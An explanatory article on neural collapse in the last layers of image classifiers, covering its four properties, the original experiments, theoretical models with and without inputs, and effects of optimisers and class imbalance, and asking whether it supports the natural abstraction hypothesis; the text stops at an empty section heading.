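# Neural collapse in the last layers of classifiers, and whether it is evidence for natural abstractions

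## What neural collapse is, and the hypothesis it might support

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that forms in the last layers of neural networks trained to sort inputs into classes. If training continues long after the network classifies all its training examples correctly, its internal representations of the examples in each class converge towards a single point. The points for different classes spread out until every pair is equally far apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found this pattern in three network architectures trained on seven image datasets, and named it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

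Networks that share no weights therefore end up with something in common. This appeals to anyone who suspects that different learners, human or artificial, find the same concepts because the world is divided up that way. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a more exact version of that suspicion. Whether neural collapse supports the hypothesis depends on what collapses and why.

### A classifier and its training

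A classifier assigns an input x, here usually an image, to one of C classes. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) splits a neural network classifier into three steps. First, the feature map, a long stack of layers that holds nearly all the parameters, turns the image into a vector h of d numbers, called the last-layer features. Next, a linear layer computes a score w_c · h + b_c for each class c, where w_c is that class's row of the weight matrix W and b_c is a number called the bias. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

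The linear layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries. The feature map therefore has to bring a white cat on snow and a black cat on a sofa to the same side of such a boundary, even though the two images have almost no pixels in common.

Training needs a target for each image. The standard one is a one-hot label, a vector with a one in the position of the correct class and zeros everywhere else. The cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y:

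loss = −log [ exp(w_y · h + b_y) / Σ_c exp(w_c · h + b_c) ]

The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the network gives a picture of a dog a probability of one half of being a dog, the loss is the same whether the other half goes to "cat" or "truck". Stochastic gradient descent lowers the average loss by slightly adjusting all the parameters, in both the feature map and the linear layer, after each small batch of examples. Practitioners usually add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters.

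Neural collapse happens after a classifier's training error has reached zero, while its loss is still falling. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. Its answer is right, so the example adds nothing to the training error, but the loss is 0.51. At a probability of 0.99 the loss is 0.01. No finite scores bring it to zero, so gradient descent can keep reducing the loss when there are no mistakes left. Training past zero error is normal practice, although Kothapalli (2022) points out in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the theory, that one would ordinarily want to avoid fitting the training data so closely.

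### The four properties

Here h_ic denotes the features of the i-th training example in class c, μ_c their plain average over the class, and μ_G the average over all classes. The geometry concerns the differences μ_c − μ_G, so "class mean" below refers to this centred vector, except where the text discusses the plain average. The definitions assume balanced data, meaning each class has n examples. Papyan and colleagues describe four things that happen together as training proceeds.

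**NC1, the collapse of within-class variation.** The within-class covariance is a d × d matrix that records how far, and in which directions, features stray from the average of their own class. It goes to zero:

Σ_W = average over i and c of (h_ic − μ_c)(h_ic − μ_c)ᵀ → 0

In the limit every training image of a dog produces the same vector, whatever the breed, pose or background.

**NC2, convergence to a simplex.** The class means approach equal length, and every pair of them approaches the same angle:

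‖μ_c − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_k − μ_G‖ → 0 for all classes c and k

cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_k − μ_G) → −1/(C−1) for all c ≠ k

The mathematical name for the resulting figure is a simplex equiangular tight frame, "simplex" for short.

**NC3, alignment of the classifier with the class means.** Put the class means side by side as the columns of a matrix M. Then, with ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of squared entries,

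Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0

Each row w_c of the linear layer thus comes to point along the mean of its own class, with the same scale factor for every class. The network's design does not force this alignment. Gradient descent adjusts W directly, whereas the class means depend on all the earlier layers.

**NC4, nearest-class-mean decisions.** For a given feature vector h, the class with the highest score becomes the class whose plain average is closest:

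argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖

A little algebra connects NC4 to the others. The squared distance from h to μ_c is

‖h − μ_G‖² − 2 (h − μ_G) · (μ_c − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the last is too, by NC2. The class with the nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product in the middle term. By NC3, this is also the class with the highest score, once the biases absorb the shift by μ_G.

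Papyan and colleagues prove the stronger result that NC3 and NC4 follow if the features satisfy NC1 and NC2 exactly and the linear layer is optimal for those features. The proof holds whether "optimal" means the least squared error or the largest margin between classes, which gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches when the features stay fixed. The four properties are therefore not independent, and a theory needs to explain only why the features collapse and why their means form a simplex.

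The labels vary a little in later work. For example, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, use NC4 to mean that the biases become equal, and treat the nearest-mean rule as a consequence of the whole set of properties.

### The simplex

The simplex can be constructed from the labels alone, by subtracting the average of the C one-hot vectors from each of them and rescaling the results to length one. With three classes, (1, 0, 0) becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) before rescaling, and the other two vectors have the same entries in a different order. The three results lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A rotated or uniformly rescaled copy still counts as a simplex, including one in a space with more dimensions.

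Because centred class means always sum to zero, their cosine must be −1/(C−1) once they have equal lengths and equal angles, so the empirical content of NC2 is those two equalities. Take C vectors of length one in which every pair has the same cosine. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1) × cosine, which is zero only when the cosine is −1/(C−1). This is also the lowest cosine that every pair can share, since a squared length cannot be negative.

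| Classes | Cosine between class means | Angle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° | corners of an equilateral triangle, seen from its centre |
| 4 | −0.333 | 109.5° | corners of a regular tetrahedron |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | CIFAR10, small photographs of animals and vehicles |
| 100 | −0.010 | 90.6° | CIFAR100, the same format with finer classes |
| 1000 | −0.001 | 90.06° | ImageNet, large photographs |

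With many classes, the simplex is hard to distinguish from a set of perpendicular axes, and random directions in high dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. A ResNet152, one of the networks in the 2020 experiments, has 2,048 last-layer features, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. An average cosine close to −0.001 would therefore not be surprising by itself. But class means do not start out as random directions. Two breeds of terrier probably begin with similar features, and the simplex requires them to end up as far apart from each other as either is from a teapot.

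Alcala and colleagues note that the means of C classes form a simplex only if the feature space has at least C−1 dimensions and each class has an equal share of the training set. Image classifiers usually meet the first condition. Language models, whose "classes" are the tens of thousands of possible next words, usually do not, so their class means form other shapes instead.

In a simplex, every pair of class means is separated by the same distance and angle. In a collapsed CIFAR10 network, for example, the angle between the cat and dog means is the same as the angle between the cat and truck means. So you can't tell from the arrangement of unlabeled class means alone which class is which, or even whether the classes are animals or digits.

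### The 2020 experiments

Papyan and colleagues used seven standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet. Where necessary, they discarded images to balance the classes, which left 5,000 per class in MNIST, 4,600 in SVHN and 600 in ImageNet. On each dataset they trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, three architectures that had won or done well in image-recognition contests, with more layers for the harder datasets. They didn't use data augmentation, a common practice in which networks train on randomly cropped or flipped copies of the images, and they removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

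Papyan and colleagues trained every network on one-hot labels with cross-entropy loss, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. Training lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. They tried 10 learning rates per architecture on ImageNet and 25 per architecture on each of the other six datasets, training 480 models in total. For each of the 21 pairings of dataset and architecture, they kept the model with the lowest test error in the last epoch. They took the terminal phase to start in the epoch when training accuracy passed 99.9 per cent, or 99.6 per cent for ImageNet, because wrong labels in several of the datasets can keep a network from reaching 100 per cent.

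For NC2, they took three measurements of both the class means and the rows of W at intervals during training. The first was the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths divided by their average length, which goes to zero as the lengths become equal. The second was the standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs of classes, which goes to zero as the angles become equal. The third was the average distance of those cosines from −1/(C−1). For NC3, they scaled W and M to unit size and measured the squared distance between them. All of these quantities fell as training went on.

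NC1 needs a more careful measure, since features can shrink because the network rescales everything. Papyan and colleagues compared the within-class covariance Σ_W with the between-class covariance Σ_B, which is the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over classes. Their measure is the trace of Σ_W Σ_B† divided by C, where † marks the pseudo-inverse, an inverse that leaves out directions in which Σ_B is zero. One can read it as noise divided by signal. The measure kept falling well into the terminal phase.

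However, the measure can miss variation within a class. C class means that sum to zero span at most C−1 dimensions, and the pseudo-inverse drops all the others. A ResNet18 on CIFAR10 has 512 features, but the ratio covers only nine directions, so variation within a class could remain in the other 503 without affecting the ratio. The plots of this ratio therefore support collapse along the directions that separate the classes, which is a weaker claim than Σ_W → 0.

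For NC4, Papyan and colleagues measured how often the network's answer differed from the class with the nearest mean, and this rate tended to zero. They used test images, with class means computed from the training images. The other measurements all used training images, which the network had already fitted, so they don't show how much collapse extends to new inputs, which is disputed.

None of this shows a network reaching the exact simplex. The plots show quantities still decreasing, and the arrows in the definitions denote a limit. Koromilas and colleagues write that standard training with cross-entropy rarely attains neural collapse in practice, even though it is the theoretical optimum. They propose replacement losses that come closer to it, which gives them some reason to stress the shortfall. Still, their claim is compatible with the plots, because nearly all networks could move towards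 a simplex while remaining some distance from it.

### Accuracy and robustness after zero error

Papyan and colleagues also tested whether the terminal phase benefits a network by comparing test accuracy at the first epoch with zero training error to test accuracy at the last epoch. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairings of network and dataset. Across all 21, the median gain was about 0.35 percentage points and the mean about 0.50. The three STL10 networks account for more than half of the total gain, with DenseNet alone rising from 67.79 to 70.81 per cent.

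The exceptions are among the harder datasets. On ImageNet, the largest dataset in the study, two of the three networks became less accurate during the phase that is supposed to help them. ResNet fell from 65.41 to 64.45 per cent and DenseNet from 65.04 to 62.38, while VGG rose from 47.26 to 50.12. On CIFAR100, DenseNet fell from 77.19 to 76.56.

There are also reasons to discount the gains. Papyan and colleagues picked each model for its test error in the last epoch, which biases comparisons with earlier epochs in favour of the last. They also cut the learning rate tenfold at two points during training, which often raises accuracy by itself, and this effect cannot be separated from that of collapse in the before-and-after figures. The safest conclusion is that collapse and a small improvement usually occurred together in these experiments.

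The robustness results are similar. For each pairing, Papyan and colleagues took 100 test images and applied DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's classification. They divided the size of that change by the size of the image. Between the first epoch with zero error and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. The mean is almost ten times the median, which implies that a few pairings gained a lot while the typical pairing gained little.

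### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Neural collapse might support the natural abstraction hypothesis, which comes from work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) breaks the hypothesis into three claims.

The first, abstractability, is the claim that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system can be summarized in far fewer dimensions than the system has. A gear consists of an enormous number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. For a gas in a closed box, chaos soon wipes out any usable knowledge of each molecule's position and speed, leaving only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

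The second claim, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, such as trees and cars. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regarded the first two claims as empirical and the third as more mathematical, to be settled ideally by theorems about which learners find which abstractions in which environments. To test convergence, he suggested training a predictor in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then looking for those abstractions inside the predictor.

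The answer matters a good deal for alignment. People care about trees and other people, but they have no definition of either in terms of atoms. If a machine learns roughly the same concepts anyway, specifying to it what people care about becomes much easier.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related conjecture within machine learning, that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The evidence is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) concludes that convergence of the overall geometry, as opposed to agreement about which inputs are close neighbours, remains an open question.

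At first sight, neural collapse looks like a small-scale example of the convergence claim. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. In a fully collapsed network, the last layer represents each training image as one of only ten points, which together span nine dimensions. This low-dimensional summary matches a human concept, and VGG, ResNet and DenseNet all arrive at it from different random starting weights.

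But the human concept was in the labels from the start, and the networks shared more than the world their data came from. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that learners under similar pressures may converge on a result that isn't a feature of the world. All 21 networks had one-hot labels, equal numbers of examples per class, the same loss and the same kind of optimiser. Five of the seven datasets also have ten classes, so networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing, and two sets of animals and vehicles all tend toward the same geometric arrangement, with a cosine of −1/9 between every pair of classes. The networks may agree because each has found divisions that exist in the world, or because the training setup pushes them all toward the same shape, whatever the pictures show.

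## Why the loss drives features into a simplex

Most mathematical models of neural collapse include the labels, the loss and the last layer, but leave out the images and how a network turns them into features. Checking whether the simplex still appears without the images is one way to find out how much of it comes from the training setup.

### A model without inputs

In a real network, the feature map computes a picture's feature vector from its pixels. In the unconstrained features model, the optimiser can set each training example's feature vector separately, to any d numbers. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed this model in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. They reasoned that a network can fit its whole training set only if its feature map is flexible enough to send the examples to a very wide range of positions, and they took this flexibility to its limit.

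Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed a version that is closer to ordinary training. Training in this version means choosing W, b and all Cn feature vectors to minimise

average cross-entropy loss + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

Here H is the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The three penalties, with strengths λ_W, λ_H and λ_b, stand in for weight decay.

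No input x appears in this formula. The minimum depends on the labels, the numbers C, n and d, and the strengths of the penalties. If someone replaced the dogs with X-ray images and the cats with bar codes, the formula and its solution would stay the same.

### The optimum, step by step

Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, gave a short proof that the simplex minimises this kind of objective. They used one feature vector per class and fixed the vectors' lengths, but their argument extends to n examples per class and to penalties.

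For any fixed W and b, the cross-entropy loss on an example is a convex function of its feature vector h. Adding the penalty on the squared length of h makes the function strictly convex, so it has exactly one lowest point. The function depends on the example only through its label, so it is the same for all n examples in a class. Their features therefore end up at the same point, which is NC1. A dog half hidden behind a fence and a dog in a clear portrait are interchangeable in the model, although in a real network the first might be harder to move to that point.

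Next, compare the classes. Write h_c for the feature vector that the examples of class c now share, and leave out the biases, which cancel in the averages below. The loss on class c is

log [ 1 + Σ_{j≠c} exp(w_j · h_c − w_c · h_c) ]

Each wrong class enters the sum in the same way. Since the exponential function is convex, the sum is smallest, for a given average of the wrong scores, when all the wrong scores are equal. For example, two wrong scores of 0 have exponentials that add up to 2, whereas scores of 2 and −2 give 7.5. Pushing one wrong class far down does not make up for letting another come close. For a similar reason, the average over all classes is lowest when every class has the same margin. Together these two facts give a lower bound:

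average loss ≥ log [ 1 + (C−1) exp(−m) ]

The number m is the average margin, meaning how far the correct score exceeds the average wrong score, averaged over the classes.

What remains is to make m as large as possible. With w̄ and h̄ for the averages of the rows and the features over the classes, a little algebra gives

m = 1/(C−1) × Σ_c (w_c − w̄) · (h_c − h̄)

Suppose all the feature vectors have one length, all the rows have another, and the two lengths multiply to s. The sum is then at most Cs. It reaches Cs only if every row points in the same direction as the features of its class, which is NC3, and if w̄ and h̄ are both zero. A component that all classes share uses up length without separating anything. The largest possible margin is therefore sC/(C−1), and the lowest possible loss is

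log [ 1 + (C−1) exp(−sC/(C−1)) ]

Only a simplex meets all these conditions. When the rows point along the features, equal wrong scores mean equal angles between the features. The features also have equal lengths and sum to zero, so they form a simplex, provided that d is at least C−1.

The penalties determine the one remaining number, s. The smallest penalty that achieves a given s is C s √(n λ_W λ_H), and the optimal s minimizes the sum of this penalty and the loss. Stronger penalties therefore shrink the simplex without changing its shape. If C√(n λ_W λ_H) is 1 or more, every feature vector is at the origin.

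Papyan and colleagues had already derived the simplex from information theory. They assumed NC1 and treated the features of a class as its mean plus a little noise. They then showed that the simplex is the only arrangement of the means that makes the probability of error fall as fast as possible as the noise goes to zero. Their derivation explains the arrangement of the means but not why the variation within a class disappears.

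### A cat, a dog and a truck

With three classes and s = 5, we can compare the simplex with an arrangement that a person might find more sensible, in which the cat and dog means are 60 degrees apart and the truck mean is 150 degrees from each. If the rows of W point along the class means in both cases, each class's score is 5 times the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and that class's mean.

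| | Simplex | Cat and dog close together |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between cat and dog | 120° | 60° |
| Angle between truck and either animal | 120° | 150° |
| Scores of a cat picture for cat, dog, truck | 5, −2.5, −2.5 | 5, 2.5, −4.3 |
| Loss on a cat or dog picture | 0.0011 | 0.079 |
| Loss on a truck picture | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |
| Average loss | 0.0011 | 0.053 |

In the second arrangement, the loss on each truck picture falls by less than 0.001, since both animals are further away. But the loss on each cat or dog picture rises by almost 0.08, so the average loss is nearly fifty times higher.

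Part of this difference comes from the choice of W. When the cat and dog features are 60 degrees apart, the loss is lower if the cat and dog rows are turned away from each other instead of pointing along the means. The best rows of the same length reduce the average loss to about 0.007, still six times the loss of the simplex.

The loss penalises feature geometry that encodes the similarity between cats and dogs. That similarity is real, but training on one-hot labels doesn't reward the network for representing it.

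The penalty on likeness weakens as the vectors grow. At s = 10, the simplex has a loss of less than 0.000001, and the second arrangement, with its rows along the means, has a loss of about 0.0045. The ratio is enormous, but gradient descent can reduce the loss only slightly by moving cats away from dogs. This may be one reason real networks approach the simplex slowly and stop short of it.

### Whether training reaches the minimum

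A global minimum explains little if optimisers get stuck before they reach it. The scores depend on the product of W and H, so the objective is not convex in the two together, and a non-convex function can have many poor local minima.

Zhu and colleagues prove two results for balanced classes. When d is at least C, every global minimum is a simplex, with each class's features collapsed to a point, the classifier's rows aligned with those points, and equal biases. When d is greater than C, the loss has no other local minima, because every other point where the gradient vanishes is a strict saddle, where the surface curves downwards in at least one direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes such points, so within the model it ends at a simplex.

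The proof works because the problem becomes convex when written in terms of the matrix of scores, WH, instead of W and H separately. At a stationary point that is not the minimum, adding some pattern of scores would lower the loss by more than it would raise the penalties, but W and H do not yet contain that pattern. If the feature space has a direction that neither W nor H uses, a small change to both along that direction can add the pattern. Zhu and colleagues assumed d > C to guarantee such a direction, and conjectured that d = C would also be enough.

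Gu and Shen (2024) proved the conjecture in *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d = K*. A network's predicted probabilities sum to one, and so do the entries of a one-hot label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is the difference between the two, so it sums to zero over the classes. W therefore has rank at most C−1 at any stationary point, which leaves a spare direction in feature space even when d equals C.

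Zhu and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like the model by training ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR10 for 200 epochs with three optimisers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD); Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter; and LBFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss. All of the collapse measures fell towards zero with all three optimisers, but test accuracy differed notably between them. Many feature maps send the training pictures to the same C corners but send other pictures to different places, so the geometry of the training features cannot explain how well a network generalises.

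Zhu and colleagues went too far in concluding that collapse does not depend on the training algorithm. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 3,900 training runs, mostly with ResNet9 and VGG9 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, and found an exception in AdamW, a popular variant of Adam. The two differ only in how they apply weight decay. Adam adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales the result for each parameter, whereas AdamW rescales the gradient alone and shrinks the weights in a separate step.

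Zhao and colleagues tracked the sum of the classifier's rows, which must be zero in a simplex. For a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, the squared length of this sum (divided by C) fell by 81 per cent under Adam, to 0.34. Under AdamW it grew to 5.33, several times its starting value. Misalignment between the rows and the class means ended at 0.29 under Adam and 0.78 under AdamW.

Their explanation uses the same fact as Gu and Shen's proof, that the gradient sums to zero over the classes. A plain gradient step therefore never changes the sum of the rows, and weight decay shrinks that sum exponentially. Zhao and colleagues prove this for SGD with any feature map. The gradient no longer sums to zero once the optimizer rescales its entries, which they show in a simplified relative of AdamW that uses only the sign of each entry, with the features held fixed in a simplex. A column of the gradient then has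 one negative entry and C−1 positive ones, so its signs add up to C−2, and the sum of the rows settles at a value other than zero.

This is consistent with the theorems of Zhu and colleagues, which concern the minimum of the loss plus the penalties, because AdamW doesn't follow the gradient of that objective. AdamW doesn't always spoil the features. In the AdamW run with the best alignment, the measures for NC1 and NC2 were 0.01 and 0.14, as low as those of any other optimiser, so the class means had come close to a simplex. But the classifier was still poorly aligned with the class means, with a misalignment of 0.49, compared with between 0.10 and 0.17 for the best runs of SGD and Adam.

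When Zhao and colleagues gradually shifted the weight decay from AdamW's form to Adam's in a ResNet9 trained on MNIST, the collapse measures improved smoothly but validation accuracy hardly changed.

### A classifier fixed in advance

The optimal classifier is known before training starts, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether a network needs to learn it. They fixed W as a standard simplex and trained only the feature map and the biases, using ResNet18 on MNIST and both ResNet18 and ResNet50 on CIFAR10. The features collapsed as much as in ordinary training, and the networks were just as accurate. The ResNet50, which they trained with data augmentation, reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the test set.

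Later comparisons by Koromilas and colleagues included a similar method, which pairs a fixed simplex with a loss designed for it. On ImageNet it reached 75.4 per cent accuracy, the same as an ordinary classifier.

In these experiments, the order of the class list determined which corner of the simplex was assigned to cats, before the network had processed any images. The feature map still had to learn from the images which ones belong together, but the experimenters alone set the positions of the class means relative to one another.

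The result can also be used to reduce the number of trainable parameters. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fixing the classifier removes 8 per cent of them in a ResNet50 and 53 per cent in ShuffleNet, a small network for mobile devices. Zhu and colleagues also reduced the feature dimension to the number of classes, which cut the size of their ResNet18 by about a fifth without reducing accuracy.

### What happens without penalties

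The derivation needed a limit on the lengths of the vectors. Without one, the loss has no minimum, because scaling up any arrangement that classifies every training example correctly brings the loss as close to zero as one likes. At s = 20, the arrangement with cat and dog close together has a loss of 0.00003, far below that of the simplex at s = 5.

A penalty on W alone does not limit the size of the features. As Koromilas and colleagues point out, one can make W ten times smaller and the features ten times larger. The scores stay the same and the penalty falls, so the features can keep growing. Ordinary weight decay also penalizes the parameters of the earlier layers, which limits the features indirectly.

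Koromilas and colleagues measured the effect of this freedom using the effective rank of the class means, which counts the directions over which the means spread evenly and equals C−1 for a simplex. Ordinary cross-entropy training reached 8.6 out of 9 on CIFAR10 but only 57.1 out of 99 on CIFAR100. NormFace, an older method that drops the biases and rescales all features and rows to length one, reached 96.2 on CIFAR100. This is good evidence that free lengths are a large part of what keeps ordinary networks from reaching the simplex, at least when there are many classes.

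The path of training can sometimes produce collapse without an explicit penalty. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Ji and colleagues that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) leads to collapse in the unconstrained features model even without weight decay. In Zhao and colleagues' own runs, which were of realistic length, weight decay was necessary.

Mixon and colleagues had found a similar effect with squared error, the squared distance between the scores and the one-hot label. This loss has a minimum even without penalties, because the scores have a finite target. But it has many minima, and they alone cannot explain collapse, because the features of a class can vary in any direction that the classifier ignores while the loss stays at zero.

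Mixon and colleagues studied gradient flow when W and H start close to zero. At first the equations are nearly linear, and one component of the pair (W, H) grows exponentially while the others stay small. In this component, the rows of W sum to zero and each feature vector is its class's row multiplied by a constant that is the same for every class, so the features are collapsed and aligned with the rows. This component dominates by the time the loss is low.

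They prove that training that starts exactly in this state ends in full collapse, as long as the rows of W span C−1 dimensions. When training starts only near zero, they rely on simulations with three classes, three examples per class and 15 feature dimensions. In these simulations, training ended closer to collapse when the starting values were smaller.

With penalties, squared error behaves much like cross-entropy, and Gu and Shen's result covers both. If the last layer has no bias, the class means become perpendicular to one another. Subtracting their overall mean gives a simplex, as it does for one-hot vectors, so NC2 still holds for the centred means. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) extends the result to a wider family of losses. Koromilas and colleagues mention that two common variants of cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss, have an optimum of the same form. Label smoothing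 softens the one-hot targets, and focal loss gives more weight to hard examples.

### Real features are not free

A real feature map uses the same parameters for every picture, so changing the features of one dog picture generally changes those of others. Weight decay also acts on these parameters, not on the features. An arrangement that is optimal for free vectors could therefore be impossible or very hard for a network to produce.

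Zhu and colleagues replied that large networks can approximate any function, so they can put the training examples wherever the model requires. They also argued that if the inputs are bounded, small weights imply small features, so weight decay indirectly penalises the features. When they trained ResNet18 with penalties on the features and the last layer in place of weight decay on all parameters, collapse looked much the same. Test accuracy fell only from 99.60 to 99.57 per cent on MNIST and from 78.42 to 77.92 per cent on CIFAR10. They also found that large networks collapsed even when the labels were random.

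These replies make the model plausible, but even if a network can reach a simplex, the simplex may not minimize the loss once each layer's weights are penalized. *The Provable Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Mondelli's summary of several theoretical results, describes a case where it doesn't, using a slightly more realistic model that keeps several of the final layers and treats only the features below them as free. In this model, collapse remains optimal with two classes, but not with more classes and more than two layers, because penalties on many layers in a row favour solutions that span even fewer dimensions than a simplex.

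Within-class collapse is more robust. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, note that features in these deeper models still shrink to one point per class, while the simplex (NC2) and the alignment (NC3) are lost. The conclusions about NC2 and NC3 therefore depend on which layer's features are treated as free variables, which is a good reason to study networks that start from actual inputs.

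### Proofs that include the data

Wu and Mondelli study a three-layer network trained on real inputs with squared error. The first layer is infinitely wide, so it is represented by a probability distribution over neurons instead of a list of weights. The second layer produces the features, and the third is linear.

Wu and Mondelli prove that NC1 holds approximately wherever the loss and the gradient with respect to the feature map's parameters are both small. When the gradient is small, weight decay keeps the features almost entirely within the span of the classifier's rows, because any component outside that span would increase the penalty without changing the scores. When the loss is small, the scores nearly equal the one-hot label. Only one feature vector satisfies both conditions, and it depends on the classifier and the label but not on the picture. Pictures of two dogs must therefore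 have almost the same features, however different the dogs look. Wu and Mondelli also prove that gradient flow with a little added noise reaches points where both the loss and this gradient are small.

The theorem's assumptions are fairly strong. The activation function must be smooth and bounded, which rules out the ReLU function that most image classifiers use. The inputs must be bounded, and some coordinate must take a different, non-zero value in every example. The theorem also does not cover the simplex.

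As a check, Wu and Mondelli trained wide but finite networks on two small tasks. In one, they grouped MNIST digits into three classes by their remainder after division by three, so that 0, 3, 6 and 9 shared a label. The within-class variation fell along with the loss and the gradient, even though different digits shared a label.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) covers architectures used in practice, and its result includes the simplex. The networks consist of L residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. A normalisation step after each block fixes the length of the feature vectors. The loss is cross-entropy or squared error, with weight decay on all the weight matrices after the first. As L grows, every global minimum of the whole network approaches a minimum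 of the unconstrained features model, and the distance shrinks roughly as 1/√L.

This is because depth lets a network move features with a smaller weight-decay penalty. Súkeník and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single number in each layer. Suppose the network has to multiply its input by e^a, and each of its L blocks multiplies by 1 + x. Setting x = a/L works when L is large, because (1 + a/L)^L approaches e^a. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squares, which is L × (a/L)² = a²/L, and this goes to zero as L grows. In the same way, a very deep residual network can carry each training example along a smooth path to any destination with almost no penalty. Its last-layer features are then effectively unconstrained, as the model assumes.

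For image classifiers, the theorem's only requirements for the data are that the classes are equally large and that no two training images are identical. The images in a class need not have anything in common.

The theorem concerns global minima, and nobody has shown that gradient descent finds them in such networks. But when Súkeník and colleagues trained ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR10 and a set of film reviews, for 5,000 epochs each, the deeper networks ended closer to full collapse, as predicted.

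The result above is for blocks with one weight matrix (in transformers, one in the part of the block after the attention step), but standard blocks have two. With two, each block in the one-number example multiplies by 1 + x², so x has to be √(a/L), and the sum of the squares no longer shrinks with depth. For these networks, Súkeník and colleagues can prove collapse only if the weight decay on all layers but the last becomes weaker as the network gets deeper. With constant weight decay, they construct a dataset for which the best solution does not approach collapse at any depth. Moving the examples to the corners of the simplex then adds a weight-decay penalty that does not vanish with depth. The size of this penalty depends on where the examples start, and therefore on the data.

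## How the geometry changes when the labels change

If the simplex comes from the labels and the loss, changing the labels should change the geometry even when the images stay the same. Researchers have made some classes rarer than others, used more classes than the feature space has dimensions, swapped one-hot label vectors for other vectors, and replaced classes with continuous quantities. In each case, a model that includes no images predicts most of the new geometry.

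### Unequal class sizes

Balanced data are unusual outside benchmarks. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, give the example of OntoNotes, a collection of annotated text in which some word classes are over a hundred times as common as others. Their layer-peeled model is a version of the unconstrained features model with two fixed budgets in place of the penalties:

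minimise the average cross-entropy loss, subject to

average over classes of ‖w_c‖² ≤ E_W

average over classes of (mean of ‖h‖² within the class) ≤ E_H

When all classes are the same size, the solution is the simplex. Fang and colleagues studied a mix of common and rare classes, where R is the size of a common class divided by the size of a rare one. The features of each class still shrink to a point, but the angles are no longer equal. As R grows, the angles between the rare classes' rows of W shrink, and past a threshold the rows coincide. This is called minority collapse. Classes with the same row get the same score on every picture, so the network can only guess among them.

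The loss is an average over examples, so when R is 1,000 the rare classes hardly affect it. Any length in W used to separate two rare classes would then reduce the loss more if it were used on the common ones. Fang and colleagues found the threshold by solving the model numerically. They proved only that the differences between the rare rows vanish as R goes to infinity.

They tested the prediction on VGG and ResNet networks, with three, five or seven of the ten classes in FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 kept common. The rows for the rare classes merged in these real networks too, and in a VGG13 with seven common CIFAR10 classes they merged close to the predicted ratio. Stronger weight decay made the rows merge sooner. In a ResNet18 with seven common CIFAR10 classes, though, the rows merged only at R = 5,000, which leaves a single image in each rare class.

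In another experiment, each rare FashionMNIST class stayed at six training images while each common class grew from six to 6,000. Accuracy on the rare classes fell. A VGG11 trained with three common classes classified only 15.3 per cent of the rare test images correctly. Showing the network the rare images more often during training raised this to 41.1 per cent at the best repetition rate tested.

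In the model, repeating each rare image R times makes all the angles equal again. The copies add no new information about shirts or sandals, so the angles depend on each class's weight in the loss, not on how much the training set reveals about the class.

### Computing the geometry from the label matrix

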